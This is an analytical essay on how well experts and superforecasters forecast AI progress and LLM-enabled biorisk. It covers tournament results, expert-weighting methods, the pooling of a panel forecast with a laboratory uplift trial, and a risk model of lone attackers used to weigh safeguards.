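In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger set of forecasts, with the advantage that nobody chose them for their surprising results. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions had known answers by September 2025.

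Four of the 38 concerned well-known AI milestones. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
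| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters had been the most accurate group.

On the AI, climate and laboratory questions alike, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This seems to have made their forecasts more accurate when little changed and less accurate when a lot did. On the climate questions, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million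 and the experts 0.60 million. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups usually agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

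Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. But a no-change rule is useless as a warning, since someone who says every year that there is no chance of a human-caused epidemic will be right until one occurs. If an epidemic did happen, a forecast of 0% would get a Brier score of 1, barely worse than the 0.994 for a forecast of 0.3%.

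Trends are a more serious alternative to expert opinion where scores change fast. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the institute asked a panel to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the institute's post, so the gap between the 2026 forecast and the result was about three problems. Still, the score came about five years earlier than the panel expected, and most of the 2022 participants had made the same kind of error.

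The institute also asked whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-term dangers. If they did, governments could give their views on catastrophic risk more weight. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With about 169 people, a correlation must reach roughly 0.15 in either direction to be significant, so the data can't exclude a weak link. The most accurate laboratory forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk.

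### Choosing whom to trust

Performance weighting seems an obvious remedy. In its best-known version, the Classical Model, experts give ranges for test questions from their field. An expert gets a high weight if the ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as they should.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compares performance weighting with simple averaging in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better in 32. That count overstates the method's advantage, because the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test would use the quantity each study was about, but analysts ask experts about such quantities because they can't observe them. Researchers therefore split the test questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to check them.

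*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* compares ways of combining expert judgments with a simple average of the experts' single best guesses. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result improved accuracy by 46%, and doing the same with performance weights improved it by 65%. About 70% of the gain thus came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which needs no test questions. Randomly shuffling answers among the experts could not produce differences between them as large as those in the real panels, so some experts are better than others, at least on questions from their own field.

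The laboratory trial and the 2022 tournament show how the choice of test questions can mislead. Suppose an organizer had started with equal trust in superforecasters and domain experts, then updated on the four AI results. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four outcomes favors the experts by about 65 to one. That ratio greatly overstates the evidence, because all four surprises had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by closer to three to one. Even that would have led the organizer to give the superforecasters less influence in predicting the laboratory trial, where they were the most accurate group.

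Weighting the forecasts also can't remove an error that all three groups share. The superforecasters had the lowest median forecast for novices with AI, at 16%, but the result was 5.2%. Any weighted average of the three groups' medians would be at least 16%.

Social scientists have studied the same problem with experiments on motivation, which produce results quickly. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) showed 208 academic experts how hard people worked at a simple online task under three incentives, then asked them to predict the results for 15 others. Nearly 10,000 people took part in the experiment, so the results were precise.

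The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 5% of the average score. A typical expert missed by 8%, and the average beat 96% of individuals. A rough calculation shows why averaging helps and where it stops helping. Treat the 5% as an error that all experts share and the rest as individual noise. The squares of the two parts add up, so the noise contributes 8² − 5² = 39. Averaging five experts divides the noise by five, which leaves an error of

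√(25 + 39/5) ≈ 5.7%

Asking five experts gives about three quarters of the benefit of asking 208, and adding thousands more would never bring the error below 5%. Averaging worked well for DellaVigna and Pope because the error their experts shared was small, whereas the shared error in the laboratory trial was large.

One study of expert forecasts found that none of the usual marks of expertise made forecasts more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers who had written about a particular incentive predicted its effect no better than others. Highly cited researchers did no better either, though the experts had expected them to do best. Across 66 projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

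Forecasters' accuracy on one incentive predicted their accuracy on the others, but much more strongly for students and online workers than for academics. A fifth of the students, selected on this and other signs of effort and ability, beat the academic experts by 15%. Selecting the best academics in the same way improved accuracy much less. This is in tension with the evidence for the Classical Model. One possible reason is that the Classical Model gives more weight to people who know how uncertain they are, which may be a more stable trait among experts than making good point forecasts.

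DellaVigna and Pope also found that people are better at ranking than at estimating amounts. Students and online workers were worse than academics at predicting how much effort each incentive would produce, but they ranked the incentives just as well. Similarly, the virologists in the laboratory survey gave poor estimates of how many novices would succeed but a good estimate of the ratio between the groups. Panels may therefore be more useful for judging which step of an attack is harder than for estimating how often people fail at it, although nobody has yet tested their rankings of attack steps directly.

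### Comparing two panels

Experts' answers can also be checked against one another, which does not require waiting for an attack. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists by early 2026. For a single forecaster, these two figures fit together only if

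0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

where p is the chance of a model matching the team by then and r is the risk if none does. Since r can't be negative, p can't exceed 20%. Most of the experts expected the match after 2030, so their answers were probably consistent when they gave them.

In April 2025 o3 matched the team, so anyone who held those views should have raised their risk estimate to 1.5%. The institute surveyed a second panel after that, before the laboratory trial's results came out. Parry and colleagues report that the panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

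Parry and colleagues do not compare the two surveys in this way, and the comparison is imperfect. The surveys had different panels, and 30 of the 77 people in the second were superforecasters. This probably explains little of the difference between the estimates, since superforecasters had given answers similar to the experts' in the first survey. The questions also differed slightly. The second survey counted outbreaks with either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a broader definition that should have raised its estimate.

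Safeguards might explain more of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened protections on their models by the second survey, and the first panel thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. But the scenario in which the risk fell that far also included a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders. Some members of the second panel may not have known about o3's result.

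The first panel's 1.5% also probably described something other than a test score. When people imagine a model that beats the best virologists, they may imagine a world that AI has changed in many other ways. The actual event was a result in a report, and little else visibly changed. If so, the fivefold increase is a poor guide to how much any particular test result should alarm a government. The institute could easily check this by asking the original 68 respondents the question again.

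The second panel's risk estimates at least moved in a sensible direction, rising with the hypothetical success rate of novices using AI. The panel also thought that success in the trial's tasks would be strongly linked to the ability to make influenza virus.

### Combining a forecast with a trial

An assessor who has both a forecast and a trial result does not need to choose between them. For ratios such as uplift, the usual method is to take logarithms and average the two, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared standard error:

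ln(combined ratio) = (w₁ ln r₁ + w₂ ln r₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 / SE²

The panel's median forecasts imply an uplift ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.31 on the log scale. The forecast has no standard error, so the assessor has to assume one.

| Assumed standard error of the forecast | Range of true ratios this allows | Weight on the forecast | Combined ratio |
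|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 to 4.05 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.63 to 8.0 | 19% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 to 10.8 | 13% | 1.4 |

If the expert forecast is given a standard error of 0.3, it gets slightly more weight than an eight-week trial with 153 people. The combined 95% interval is then 1.1 to 2.7, which rules out AI making no difference. With a standard error of 0.8, the interval is 0.8 to 2.5, which doesn't. A finding that AI helps novices, if based on the first interval, would therefore rest mostly on an assumption about how accurate the experts are.

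The middle row uses a rough estimate of the standard error from elsewhere in the record. Machine-learning experts predicted that METR's programmers would take 0.62 times as long with AI as without it, but the programmers took 1.19 times as long, a miss of about 0.65 on the logarithmic scale. One miss in another field is weak evidence for a standard error, but it suggests that 0.3 is too small. An assessor can't take the standard error from the laboratory trial itself, because that would use the same result twice.

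The formula also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high. Since forecasters tend to overestimate effects, an assessor might first lower the forecast. Lowering it from 2.25 to 1.5, for example, gives a combined ratio of 1.4 if the forecast's standard error is 0.3 and 1.3 if it is 0.8, so the weight given to the experts hardly matters.

The choice of trial result affects the combined estimate as much as the choice of weights does. The trial's simple ratio of 0.79 has a much wider interval than the pooled estimate. Combining it with the forecast gives 1.8 if the forecast's standard error is 0.3, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. A small trial gives the forecast more weight, so any error in the forecast has a larger effect.

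### What no trial can measure

Laboratory uplift is one of several quantities that determine the risk of an attack. Righetti multiplies six such quantities in his model of lone attackers. The table gives his estimates for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the group whose laboratory ability AI raises most in his scenario.

| Quantity | Without AI's help | With AI's help | Possible evidence |
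|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graduates | About 20 million | Same | Official statistics |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | About 1% | About 11% | Laboratory trials |
| Share the authorities would stop | Judged from past cases | Same | Past plots, which are few |
| Share of capable people who would try in a year | About 0.03 per million | About 0.06 per million | Almost none |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | About 20% (10% to 40%) | Same | No ethical experiment |
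| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | Same | Past epidemics |

One per cent of 20 million graduates is 200,000 people. If 0.03 in a million of them attempt an attack each year, there would be one attempt about every 170 years. No survey or experiment could measure a rate that low. Righetti doubles it for the scenario with AI, which is a judgment about human motives. He reasons from case studies of terrorism, comparable events in other fields and interviews with experts, and someone else could make a different judgment from the same material.

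The weighting example shows how little of the total uncertainty a trial can remove. If AI multiplied the share of people able to make a virus by 1.4 in every group and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the model would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%. With a multiplier of 1.7, it would rise to 0.26%. Settling how much to trust the laboratory forecasters would therefore change the estimate by 0.05 percentage points, while the 90% range around the 0.15% starting point runs from 0.02% to 1.4%.

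Trials are still valuable for testing extreme cases, such as the elevenfold rise in ability that Righetti assumes. If a trial with newer models found a rise that large, the risk estimate would have to increase several-fold, regardless of assumptions about motives.

Righetti's eleven reviewers gave their estimates while reviewing his report and had seen his reasoning and numbers, so their agreement with him is less reassuring than it looks. He acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions on other topics, including nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

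### The case for discounting expert judgment heavily

One argument for giving elicited judgments little weight is that the errors were large even under favorable conditions. METR paid its experts for accuracy and told them the details of the trial, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The laboratory panel was asked about a specific experiment that was already running. Forecasts of rare attacks have none of these advantages. Forecasters won't be paid for accuracy any time soon, and they will get no feedback to help them improve.

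Subject expertise did not help either, since the virologists made the least accurate predictions about virology work. If specialists are no better than generalists, and neither group predicts better than a trend line, a government might do as well by extending the trend instead of convening a panel. The gap between the two panels' risk estimates also suggests that some answers may depend more on how a question is worded than on any stable belief.

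Reporting only a median, such as 0.3%, also hides how little the respondents agreed. The middle half of the laboratory panel's first answers spanned a two-hundredfold range.

### The case for keeping it

The main argument for still asking experts is that trials can't test some parts of the problem, and organizations make assumptions about those parts whether or not they ask. A company that releases a model without estimating how many people would misuse it has still assumed a number, but nobody can check or criticize that number because it was never written down. The early forecasts about the laboratory trial were useful because they were on record. In its post about the trial, METR calls such predictions a very useful reference point, since without them the result could have seemed obvious afterwards.

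For some decisions, expert judgment is also the only evidence available in time. According to METR's post, companies probably needed months to develop their recent filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests. A company that waits for a trial to find serious uplift will start building its safeguards too late, so it has to use a forecast, even a poor one, to decide when to start. METR accepts in the same post that trials may be "first among equals" as evidence but warns against letting them replace all other safety testing.

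Some of the errors are also fixable. The programming and laboratory panels had to guess how people perform without AI, or how AI performs in a setting nobody had measured. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had three real results to start from and did well on average. Panels forecasting the next laboratory trial will know that about 7% of novices succeeded without AI, although they may rely on that number too much.

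Discounting expert judgment also has a drawback, because an assessor who ignores a panel must rely on something else. In biology, the obvious alternatives are benchmark scores and the absence of past attacks. Benchmark scores alone would have exaggerated AI's usefulness in the laboratory even more than the panel did. The absence of attacks is very weak evidence about risks this low.

How accurate an assessor needs to be depends on the decision. Righetti estimates that if AI gained both of the abilities in his main scenario, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values these at roughly $100 billion, which he notes is the level at which OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe. His reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $50 billion at the same value per death. He calls the two sets of estimates similar, but only his own reaches OpenAI's threshold.

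Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year and prevent half of the added harm would be worth buying even if Righetti's estimate of that harm were almost fifty times too high, so a rough judgment is enough. More accuracy is needed if the only safe option is to withhold a model whose benefits are worth $70 billion a year, because withholding it would be justified under his estimate but not under his reviewers' estimate. An assessor would then need a panel accurate to within a factor of two, but the panel that forecast the laboratory trial overestimated the success of novices with AI by a factor of five.
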